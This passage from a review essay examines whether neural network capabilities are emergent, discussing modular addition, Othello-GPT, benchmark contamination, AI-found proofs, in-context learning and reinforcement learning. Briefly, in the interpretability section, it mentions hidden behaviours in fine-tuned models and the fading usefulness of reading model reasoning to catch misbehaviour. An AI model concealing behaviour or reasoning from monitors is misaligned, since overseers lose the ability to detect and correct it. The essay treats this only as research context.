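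*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the different networks share an abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 4 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition and seven meet the second, but only 17 meets both. In a similar but approximate way, each frequency in a network favours a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share.

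*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric account to other operations, including combining permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. But according to McCracken and colleagues, later work on networks trained to combine permutations under identical conditions found a different mechanism. An explanation that fits one network well may therefore fail for another. For modular addition, however, the description of numbers as points on a circle held even though the account of how the network combines them contained an error. This supports treating it as a coarse-grained description, which should not depend on every lower-level detail.

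### The board inside Othello-GPT

In modular addition, the training examples include the right answers. Othello-GPT, by contrast, is a test of whether a network can form a useful representation of something its training data never show. In the board game Othello, placing a disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

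In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict legal moves from lists of Othello moves. As *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, they used probes, small models that learn to read information from a network's activations, to recover the full board. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. Their probes were nonlinear, so the probes might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda and others later answered this objection by showing that a simpler, linear probe could recover the board if the pieces were labeled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

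*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the published network. The network's predicted move was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, and a linear probe recovered the board state with an accuracy of 0.99. Since a probe might get many squares right without tracking flips, the study compared this accuracy with that of a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. The probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The network must therefore represent much of what flipping does to the board.

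Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell call Othello-GPT a possible example of emergence through compression, but they raise two doubts. One is that there was only weak evidence that the board representation causes the predictions. This objection gives too little weight to the editing experiments. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) treats such experiments as evidence that a representation plays a role in prediction, although it denies that this alone shows an understanding of the world.

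The other doubt comes from a post called *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. If the title is right, the network may rely on many narrow rules instead of one compact procedure. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that Othello-GPT has an internal world model but also uses various brittle heuristics, so the world model only partly explains its behaviour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Individual neurons could follow narrow rules in either step.

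The two sides are therefore mostly right about different things. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent work has converged on defining a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. By that definition, the latest evidence strongly favours a world model, even if the rules that compute it are untidy. But the network may have compressed the state of the game much better than the rules. Whether that is enough for emergence by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's standard depends on how much compression they require.

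### What an explanation changes

Explaining a structure does not make it less new. The network that adds on a circle has an organised set of frequencies that its random initial weights lacked, and understanding how they work does not change that. But an explanation can show that a structure formed earlier in training than it seemed. A checkpoint saved after 9,000 passes already contains much of the trigonometric method but still fails on unseen pairs. Compared with that checkpoint, the final network has a new capability but mostly the same method.

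Explaining a network's internal structure affects non-deducibility differently depending on the deduction base, meaning the facts the deduction starts from. Anyone with the trained weights and the architecture could already deduce the network's answers, so the explanation only gives them a much shorter, though approximate, derivation. People who were puzzled by the network's success can now understand it, so for them it is no longer epistemically emergent.

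If the base contains only the training set-up, explaining the finished network does not by itself make anything deducible. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when grokking will happen. Their restricted loss falls before the test loss does, but calculating it requires the five key frequencies, which they found by examining the finished network. An existing theory of how networks arrange the categories they learn to distinguish would also have predicted the wrong structure. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse*, that theory implies that P possible answers should occupy P − 1 dimensions, which for addition modulo 113 would be 112 instead of the two that a circle needs.

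An explanation of one network can still help to predict the next. McCracken and colleagues assumed that neurons learn sine and cosine waves, and derived that the number of frequencies a deep network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirmed this in networks trained with many different moduli. Their assumption came partly from earlier studies of trained networks, so they did not deduce the result from the training set-up alone. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used the trigonometric account to redesign the network. The redesign removed the freedom to memorise in other ways, which was expected to shorten the delay, and the paper reports that learning did speed up.

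Other researchers look for warning signs that do not require the key frequencies. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that one measure of curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights change, rises steeply 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Artificially increasing the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner, so the rise is not sufficient to cause it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a statistic that falls as a network's representations concentrate on fewer dimensions. This statistic gave about 12,000 steps of warning on average, but explained only about half of the variation in the time remaining. A spectral indicator in Howe's own study failed a confirmatory test, which is a reason for caution about such signs.

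### Does an explanation remove the emergence?

Humphreys is more sceptical in The Brains Blog's *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, arguing that the compositionality of image-recognition networks "undermines the original sense that emergent processes are occurring". Humphreys defines conceptual emergence as occurring when people need a different representational apparatus to understand a phenomenon or represent it effectively. These networks seemed to fit that definition because each layer has its own representations, which nobody could initially interpret. Researchers then found a way to translate a layer's contents back into pixels. This showed that the early layer represented edges and the next one represented combinations of edges.

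The discovery removes some of the mystery, but something composed of existing parts can still be novel, as the exclusive-or network shows. Humphreys's conclusion is more plausible if emergence requires later representations to be irreducible to earlier ones. Even then, Humphreys is cautious about the evidence, because the readable pictures might be artefacts of the translation. Covering part of an object can also make a network fail suddenly, which suggests its representations may not combine as reliably as words do.

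Humphreys's definition can also give the opposite result. To understand the network that adds, researchers had to describe angles and frequencies instead of individual weights. Their explanation depends on this different representational apparatus. If needing such an apparatus makes something conceptually emergent, a successful explanation can be evidence of emergence.

Nanda and colleagues see no conflict between explanation and emergence, since they present their work as a way to understand emergent behaviour and still use the term after explaining the network. They call a capability emergent if it is qualitatively new and arises with more weights, data or training, which is a novelty criterion. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell go further and argue that nobody can justify a claim of emergence in a language model without identifying the coarse-grained variables behind the capability. They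 could therefore use an explanation to establish that a capability is emergent, even if Humphreys would say that the same explanation ends its emergence.

### How far explanations reach in large models

Some findings from small networks carry over to larger ones. Zhou and colleagues found that pre-trained language models also use wave-like features to add numbers. Researchers have also found planning. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when a language model reaches the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, it activates features for possible rhyme words before writing the second line. These findings explain particular steps, but much of the surrounding computation remains unexplained.

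Complete explanations have proved much harder. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who concluded that apparently only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, methods that worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and features that seemed to represent one concept turned out to be much vaguer.

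Two leading research teams have since changed their priorities. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why a team at Google DeepMind stopped pursuing complete understanding of models and turned to work it could test against concrete safety goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December 2026, describes a similar change at Anthropic. Over the previous year, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms. It now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less effective way to catch misbehaviour.

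Partial explanations are still improving. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

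Researchers can still look for the kind of evidence that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell ask for without a complete account of the mechanism. A causal graph almost as detailed as the network would explain its behaviour but coarse-grain very little. A much shorter description could support a claim of emergence if it reliably predicted the behaviour and showed which internal variables produced it. Tools that translate internal activity into text might eventually provide such descriptions. Anthropic's team is making progress on them, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

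## Capabilities that are new relative to the training data or the base model

Nobody disputes that the circle inside the addition network is new relative to the network's initial random weights. Most arguments about whether language models can do anything new instead concern novelty relative to the text a model learned from or the base model that existed before post-training.

A model that correctly answers 347 + 231 may be repeating a line from its training data, or recombining skills it learned separately, such as adding single digits and working column by column. If nothing in the training data demonstrates addition or any of its steps, addition is a new kind of capability relative to that data.

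Whether a model is recombining skills or doing something of a new kind depends on how finely one divides skills. For example, one can work out a sum slowly by counting. A corpus that teaches counting but never mentions sums lacks addition if addition is treated as a single skill, but if addition is divided into smaller skills, the corpus teaches the main one.

### Testing for repetition

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers are in the training data. The most common check looks for long runs of words that a question shares with the corpus. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words and compared the model's score on a whole benchmark with its score on the questions that had no match. This check misses paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion weights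 on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4, and the usual overlap checks did not flag the reworded questions.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training corpus. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether a benchmark was in the corpus, provided the model's token probabilities are available. The questions in a published benchmark are often in an arbitrary order, and a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically give that order a higher probability than others. Suppose someone compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, and the model gives the published order the highest probability. Without contamination, the chance of this would be 1 in 100. The test can miss contamination if the model was trained on the questions in a different order.

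Memorisation is easier to test directly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether they continued it word for word. Models did so more often when they were larger, when the opening was longer, and when the passage was repeated many times in the training data.

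Researchers can also write new questions, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, matching the style and difficulty of a popular set of word problems. Some families of models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

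A harder test changes the rules of a familiar task. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven tasks with altered rules, including arithmetic in unusual bases. The models often did better than chance but consistently worse than under the usual rules. The better-than-chance results rule out pure recitation, but they don't show how much of the usual performance is recitation. McCoy and colleagues had predicted that models would do worse on any rare task, even one they can work out.

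All of these tests compare a model with text that somebody has looked at. *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an article in *The Decoder*, describes a case in which nobody had searched widely enough. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that were missing from the website but already published.

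### A thousand skills, six at a time

Arora and Goyal (2023) offered a way to establish novelty without searching a corpus, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. Their argument relies on counting. Given 1,000 skills, such as using a metaphor or applying a simple law of physics, the number of ways to choose six of them is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 × 995) / 720 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵

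A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 500 billion passages of 30 tokens each. If every passage showed a different combination of six skills, the corpus would include about 0.04% of the possible combinations. So a model that does well on randomly chosen combinations must be combining skills in ways it has never seen.

The number of skill combinations covered depends on how many skills fit into a passage. A passage showing 20 skills would contain 38,760 different sets of six, and 500 billion such passages could in principle cover every combination several times over. A 30-token passage is too short to show 20 distinct skills, so the argument holds for short texts but is weaker for long documents.

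Arora and Goyal also explain why larger models should be able to combine more skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and use scaling laws to relate a fall in the loss to a fall in the model's errors on questions about the text. In a simplified example, a model that fails at each skill 2% of the time, independently, fails at a combination of three about 5.9% of the time. If its error rate on each skill halves to 1%, it fails about as often at a combination of six. A smooth improvement on single skills therefore lets the model handle a vast number of new combinations. In real text, skills are not randomly distributed (metaphors, for example, are much more common in poems than in tax law), so the theory needed testing.

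In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues asked models to demonstrate a random set of skills in a few sentences on a random topic. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers estimated that many of these combinations could not have occurred in its training text. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models became better at combining four or five skills, including skills that were absent from the fine-tuning texts.

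These results are good evidence that models recombine skills, but they aren't evidence of any skill missing from the training data, because the argument starts from a list of skills that the data supply.

### A proof that no corpus contained

Mathematics gives a stricter test, because mathematicians keep track of what they have proved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* distinguishes this result from earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems because the problem had been considered hard for eight decades and the solution needed tools from a distant field. *Automation Without Understanding* explains that those tools were class field towers, which number theorists had already developed for other purposes. In Scientific American's *OpenAI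 announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck says that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a harder case. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions all at once. Each condition mentions at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every method needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε greater than 0. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, or 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 variables. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), an entry in a collection of open problems, the best known method in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps,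 or about 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables.

On 26 October OpenAI released *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and Anthropic released *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* a few hours later. AI models had found both algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every positive ε. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker exponents, under an older hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict.

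The companies' training corpora are private, so outsiders cannot search them for the proof. But hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis, and even Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic, had no refutation. It is hard to believe that everybody had missed a published refutation, the way one website's owner had missed the solutions to the ten Erdős problems.

The result is therefore new relative to the training text. It is also deducible, since both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step from the axioms. The theorem already followed from those axioms in 1999. It still counts as new even though the training text contains the axioms and the rules of logic, and so contains the theorem implicitly. If implicit presence ruled out novelty, no theorem could be new to anyone who knew the axioms. The collapse objection similarly implies that salt has no power that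 sodium lacks.

The theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, but those axioms imply nothing about what Anthropic's model can do. Without running the training and then the model, nobody knows how to deduce from the training set-up that the model would prove the theorem.

### Is the ability to find such a proof new in kind?

The algorithm itself is partly a recombination. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's version works, in outline:

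1. Convert the task of counting the assignments that satisfy every condition into one large sum over a network, in which each pair of nodes shares a string of bits.
2. Rewrite the requirement that the two ends of a link agree as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is cheap to calculate in its own order.
3. Merge groups of nodes, term by term, and apply the same procedure to the merged network.

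Sums over networks of this kind were already a standard tool, and so was splitting a 3-SAT problem into simpler ones with fewer conditions, which the algorithm also needs. Majdoddin asks whether step 2 is just two older techniques in another form. On a network of three nodes, it adds nothing to them. On four nodes, if each link can take N values, step 2 needs about N^3.93 operations, given current estimates of how fast computers can multiply matrices, while both older techniques need at least N⁴. The combination does something that neither technique does alone, just as the exclusive-or network does something that none of its units does alone.

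The algorithm has no practical benefit. Majdoddin improved it but estimates that it still overtakes the best earlier methods only beyond about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables, a number with more than two billion digits.

However, the algorithm is a single output and could be a lucky success after many failures. Luck is less likely because two models from different companies reached the result. Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish news report, says that both models reached it on 16 October and calls the proofs almost identical. Majdoddin's analysis suggests that the proofs differ, because OpenAI's algorithm falls outside the class that contains Anthropic's and the computation it needs grows in a different way. If the proofs do differ, the models are also less likely to have copied the same forgotten source. There were also other successes.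 UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves, at the same time.

There is fairly good evidence that models can prove theorems that experts had failed to prove. Whether this capability is new in kind relative to the data depends on what counts as the same kind. The training text contains huge numbers of proofs in which mathematicians adapt a known method to a new problem, so it demonstrates the general task, but it contains no successful attempt at this problem. One can describe the models as doing what the text demonstrates, but better, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would add that such rich training text weakens the case for emergence. But anyone who denies that the capability is new because the methods were already known must also deny that most human mathematics is new.

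Evidence about how the models found their proofs might help settle the question. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that a person who solves a problem shares the thinking that led to the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself. For that reason, Impagliazzo would have preferred that a human make the discovery. A published proof doesn't show whether its finder tried known combinations until one worked or began with an idea that no text suggested.

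### Does in-context learning explain the rest?

A capability can also be new relative to the base model. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that post-training adds much less than it seems to. Berti and colleagues describe in-context learning as a model's ability to generalise from a few examples in its prompt to a task it was not directly trained on, without any change to its weights.

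Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on models up to the size of GPT-3. When they tested base models without solved examples, most of the supposedly emergent abilities disappeared. They attribute the remaining ones to memory and knowledge of language. Instruction-tuned models did better than base models without examples, but Lu and colleagues think the tuning only teaches a model to apply in-context learning to an instruction, as it would to examples. They conclude that the abilities are "not truly emergent".

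One reply is that models acquire in-context learning itself during training. Berti and colleagues call it scale-dependent, so it may be novel relative to smaller models. Explaining twenty abilities by in-context learning leaves fewer abilities to explain, but how models acquire in-context learning still needs an explanation.

Another reply is that a few examples cannot contain the skill a model then uses. Baeumel and colleagues' models added three-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing one solved sum. Countless rules fit one sum, so the models must have learned to add during pre-training, and the example presumably indicated which task to perform. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice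 tasks.

Examples in a prompt can also sometimes teach a model a rule. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, marking favourable film reviews as unfavourable. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while large ones tended to follow it. "In-context learning" therefore covers both recognising a familiar task and picking up an unfamiliar rule, and only the first suggests that the base model already had the ability.

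Lu and colleagues' experiments support the narrower claim that if a base model can perform a task when given examples, instruction tuning did not create that ability but changed the conditions under which the model shows it. Failure without examples is weaker evidence that an ability is missing, because the prompt alone may not get a base model to attempt an answer.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

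Their study came before the main wave of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward, so this method may only make the model more likely to do things the base model could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

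pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 1,000 attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model always solves one problem in 200 and never solves the others, its average success rate is also 0.5%, but more attempts won't solve any more problems.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model has a 0.5% chance on every problem, while training has produced a model with a 90% chance on half of the problems and none on the rest:

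| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 39% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

Here training has made the model far more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can ever solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods they tested did not produce new patterns of reasoning, but that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did.

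Some of the base models' successes may have been guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues read a sample of solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in many of them. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, and the trained model kept its lead on some of the tests even when the models had many attempts.

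*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports much longer training on a wider range of tasks. The resulting model solved some problems on which its base model failed in every attempt, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. But a run of failures doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. A model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt will fail 1,000 times in a row about 5% of the time.

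*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner test, because the researchers controlled what the model already knew. They invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations then enabled the model to carry out longer combinations. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor ordinary fine-tuning on the combinations of two had this effect. This is the kind of novelty Arora and Goyal describe, in which a model gains the ability to chain skills it already has.

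However, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning occasionally uncovered solutions the base model had missed, but lost more solutions than it gained.

By the start of 2026, the best-supported answer was that whether reinforcement learning adds new capabilities depends on the base model and the training problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only if pre-training had left room for improvement and the reinforcement learning problems were difficult but not out of reach. The models carried their reasoning over to an unfamiliar setting only if pre-training had included at least a little material from that setting. Yang Yue and colleagues' negative result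 may therefore be correct for the models and methods they tested but not for reinforcement learning in general.

### How often is often enough?

Part of this dispute is about the word "present". A language model, even an untrained one, gives every token a probability above zero, so it gives some probability to every text of finite length, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. With unlimited attempts, any model would eventually write the proof, and no ability would be new relative to any model. A claim about what a base model can already do is therefore meaningful only with a limit on k, the number of attempts.

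If a capability requires reliable success, as it does here, a model whose success rate on a single attempt rises from 0.5% to 90% has gained a new capability. If one success in 1,000 attempts is enough, the model has improved at one it already had. Neither threshold is wrong, but the first suits a person who asks a chatbot a question once, and the second suits a researcher who wants to know what further training could bring out.

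It also matters whether anything can recognise the right answer. If a base model finds a proof in 0.5% of attempts and a program such as Lean checks each attempt, the two together have a 99% chance of finding the proof within 1,000 attempts. That system has the capability, even by the strict standard. Without a checker, the user has no way to tell which one of about 200 answers is correct.

On long tasks, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can matter as much as teaching it a new skill. If a proof takes 200 steps, all of which have to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the proof about seven times in ten billion attempts, and would need about a billion attempts for an even chance of finding it. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it completes the proof 13% of the time. The training taught it no new steps, but only the trained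 model would find the proof in an affordable number of attempts.

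## Whether emergence in neural networks is ontological

Comparing a model with its training data or its base model can show that a capability is new, but not whether its emergence is ontological, meaning that it belongs to the network itself whatever anyone knows about it. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that it does. Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that the debates about scale, test metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning have been about accompanying signs of emergence and have missed its nature. In outline, the argument is:

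1. Nobody can derive a model's abilities analytically from the behaviour of its individual neurons, or the behaviour of the neurons from the abilities.
2. No neuron has such an ability by itself. The network acquires it because many neurons interact nonlinearly.
3. Whatever arises in this way satisfies a universal principle of emergence, which also holds in physics, chemistry and biology.
4. So the abilities are emergent, whatever the facts about scale, metrics, loss thresholds or in-context learning.

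Premise 1 relies on non-deducibility, while Premise 2 relies on novelty relative to single neurons. Havlík moves between the two criteria. In the paper's closing statement of the argument, Havlík appeals to novelty, saying that neurons together produce properties that none of them has. But Havlík appeals to non-deducibility when arguing that reductionists cannot explain these properties. Novelty relative to single neurons is easy to establish, but it is compatible with a complete explanation in terms of neurons. Non-deducibility would be a more serious problem for reductionists if Havlík could establish it.

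### Deriving the whole from its neurons

"The behaviour of the neurons" in premise 1 could mean the general rule that every neuron follows. We can't deduce anything about addition from that rule, because networks that can't add follow it too. The phrase could also mean a complete description of every neuron, including its weights and connections. Given that description and an input, anyone can work out the network's output one layer at a time.

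Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, and compares training with the cellular automata that Bedau calls weakly emergent. So by "no analytical way" Havlík seems to mean that there is no formula or shortcut, which leaves derivation by computation. Havlík prefers to speak of "realisation" instead of simulation, because the only way to infer such properties is to make them occur. This is a fair point about networks, since a simulated network does the same computation as the original, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain. Still, the realisation is also a derivation, because each step follows from earlier ones by a known rule.

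At one point Havlík makes the stronger claim that, even in principle, a detailed description of a network's neurons gives no satisfactory way to deduce how the network generalises. The network that adds modulo 113 is a counterexample. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so someone with the weights could compute every answer and prove how many are right, including answers to pairs not in the training data. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this check, but that is a practical limit.

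The reverse derivation, from abilities to neurons, does fail, because many different sets of weights produce the same ability. But it also fails for properties that nobody calls emergent, such as total weight. If three pieces of metal weigh 9 kg together, they could weigh 3 kg each or 2, 3 and 4 kg.

### A principle that admits three neurons

Premise 2 is right to mention nonlinearity, because without it extra layers add nothing to what a network can compute. If one linear unit doubles a number and the next triples the result, the pair multiplies by six, which neither unit does alone. But a single linear unit with a weight of 6 could replace them both, and any stack of linear layers can be replaced by one layer in the same way. Nonlinear layers can't be merged like this, which is why deep networks can learn complicated tasks.

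But the exclusive-or network also satisfies premise 2. Its three threshold units are nonlinear, none of them computes exclusive-or alone, and the network needs all of them. If the universal principle requires only this, a hallway light switch could rely on emergence as much as a language model does.

Havlík might accept that result, since *Hierarchická emergentní ontologie*, the book that sets out the principle, presents it as universal and applies it to cellular automata, some of which are very simple. But then satisfying the principle does not show that a property resists derivation, because a four-row table is enough to derive everything the exclusive-or network does. Alternatively, Havlík could require a large number of interacting parts. The 2025 paper calls complexity a prerequisite for phase transitions but does not say how much is enough. The book does not settle this either, because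 it deliberately gives no formal definition of the principle, on the grounds that the principle's presuppositions describe it well enough.

Havlík's conclusion is more plausible if we read the argument as one about novelty. Havlík asks readers to imagine that developers had only built large models. Nobody could then have defined emergence by comparison with small models, yet the large ones would have the same abilities. Changing the metric on a graph doesn't remove an ability either. Both points are correct and show that novelty relative to neurons does not depend on the shape of a scaling curve. However, the researchers who studied those curves mostly asked whether anyone could predict the abilities, and Havlík's conclusion doesn't answer that question.

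The argument about in-context learning is weaker, because inputs of the same kind can have different effects. Havlík points out that instructions, solved examples and questions all reach the network as patterns of numbers, and that nothing at that level marks some of them as special. He concludes that the resulting ability belongs to the whole network, inputs included. But researchers can remove the solved examples, keep the question and see whether the model still succeeds, which is how Lu and colleagues tested their explanation.

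Havlík's best reply to all these objections is that ontological emergence doesn't require derivation to fail. The book argues that the distinction between weak and strong emergence is only apparent, and that both are instances of one principle. If so, a capability can be deduced by computation and still emerge in the network itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts weak emergence as ontological, though it keeps the distinction. So Havlík may be right that the emergence is ontological. But the paper also describes emergent phenomena as a new order of existence with special laws, which the argument does not establish.

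### Does thermodynamics follow from the motion of particles?

Havlík supports premise 3 with an analogy. Physicists found the laws of heat before they knew much about molecules, and later explained those laws with statistical mechanics, which describes the average behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Havlík says it is still debatable whether this explanation is a true derivation, because some of the quantities it uses come from experiments or from the large-scale theory. If wholes in general do not follow from their parts, it would be reasonable to expect the same of neural networks.

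In *Contextual Emergence of Physical Properties* (2020), Bishop and Ellis defend this view of temperature. In thermodynamics, temperature presupposes equilibrium, a state in which it is uniform and unchanging. But in statistical mechanics the particles always fluctuate, so nothing is perfectly uniform or unchanging. They conclude that equilibrium is a further condition, which the laws of the particles do not supply. They also argue that, mathematically, temperature cannot belong to the same system of measurable quantities as the mechanical properties of particles.

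Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, takes the more usual view that temperature is a simple coarse-graining. For N particles of mass m and speed v, in suitable units, it is

T = (1/3) m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N)

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. With 100 particles the fluctuations are about 10%, so temperature is a rough concept. With 10²² particles, they are about one part in a hundred billion. Statistical mechanics therefore explains both why thermodynamics works and where it stops being useful.

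Part of this dispute is about whether a derivation may replace an exactly constant quantity with one that is constant to eleven decimal places. Neither answer helps Havlík much. Nobody can track 10²² molecules, so physicists have to argue about what would follow if someone did, but a computer derives the behaviour of a whole neural network from its neurons every time the network runs.

### Conditions that the architecture does not supply

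Bishop and Ellis's account of temperature is an example of contextual emergence. *Contextual Emergence in the Description of Properties* (Bishop and Atmanspacher, 2006) illustrates the idea with temperature and molecular structure. In contextual emergence, the lower level supplies some of the necessary conditions for a higher-level property but no sufficient ones, and the context supplies the rest. For instance, quantum mechanics makes lasers possible but does not imply that any exist, because a laser also needs specially prepared atoms and a cavity that traps the light, though no new force. Bishop and Ellis contrast contextual emergence with reduction, where the lower level supplies necessary and sufficient conditions, and with radical emergence, where it supplies neither.

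In *Contextual Emergence*, Bishop (2022) applies the idea to machine learning. A network's architecture supplies some of the conditions for its performance, and the data from training and use supply the others. Bishop's example is face-recognition software that failed to recognise Black women because too few of the training images showed them.

This supports Havlík's claim that a capability depends on more than the general properties of neurons. It does not show that the capability is irreducible, because we can include the missing conditions in the deduction base. For a network's ability to do addition, for example, we can include the training data or the trained weights.

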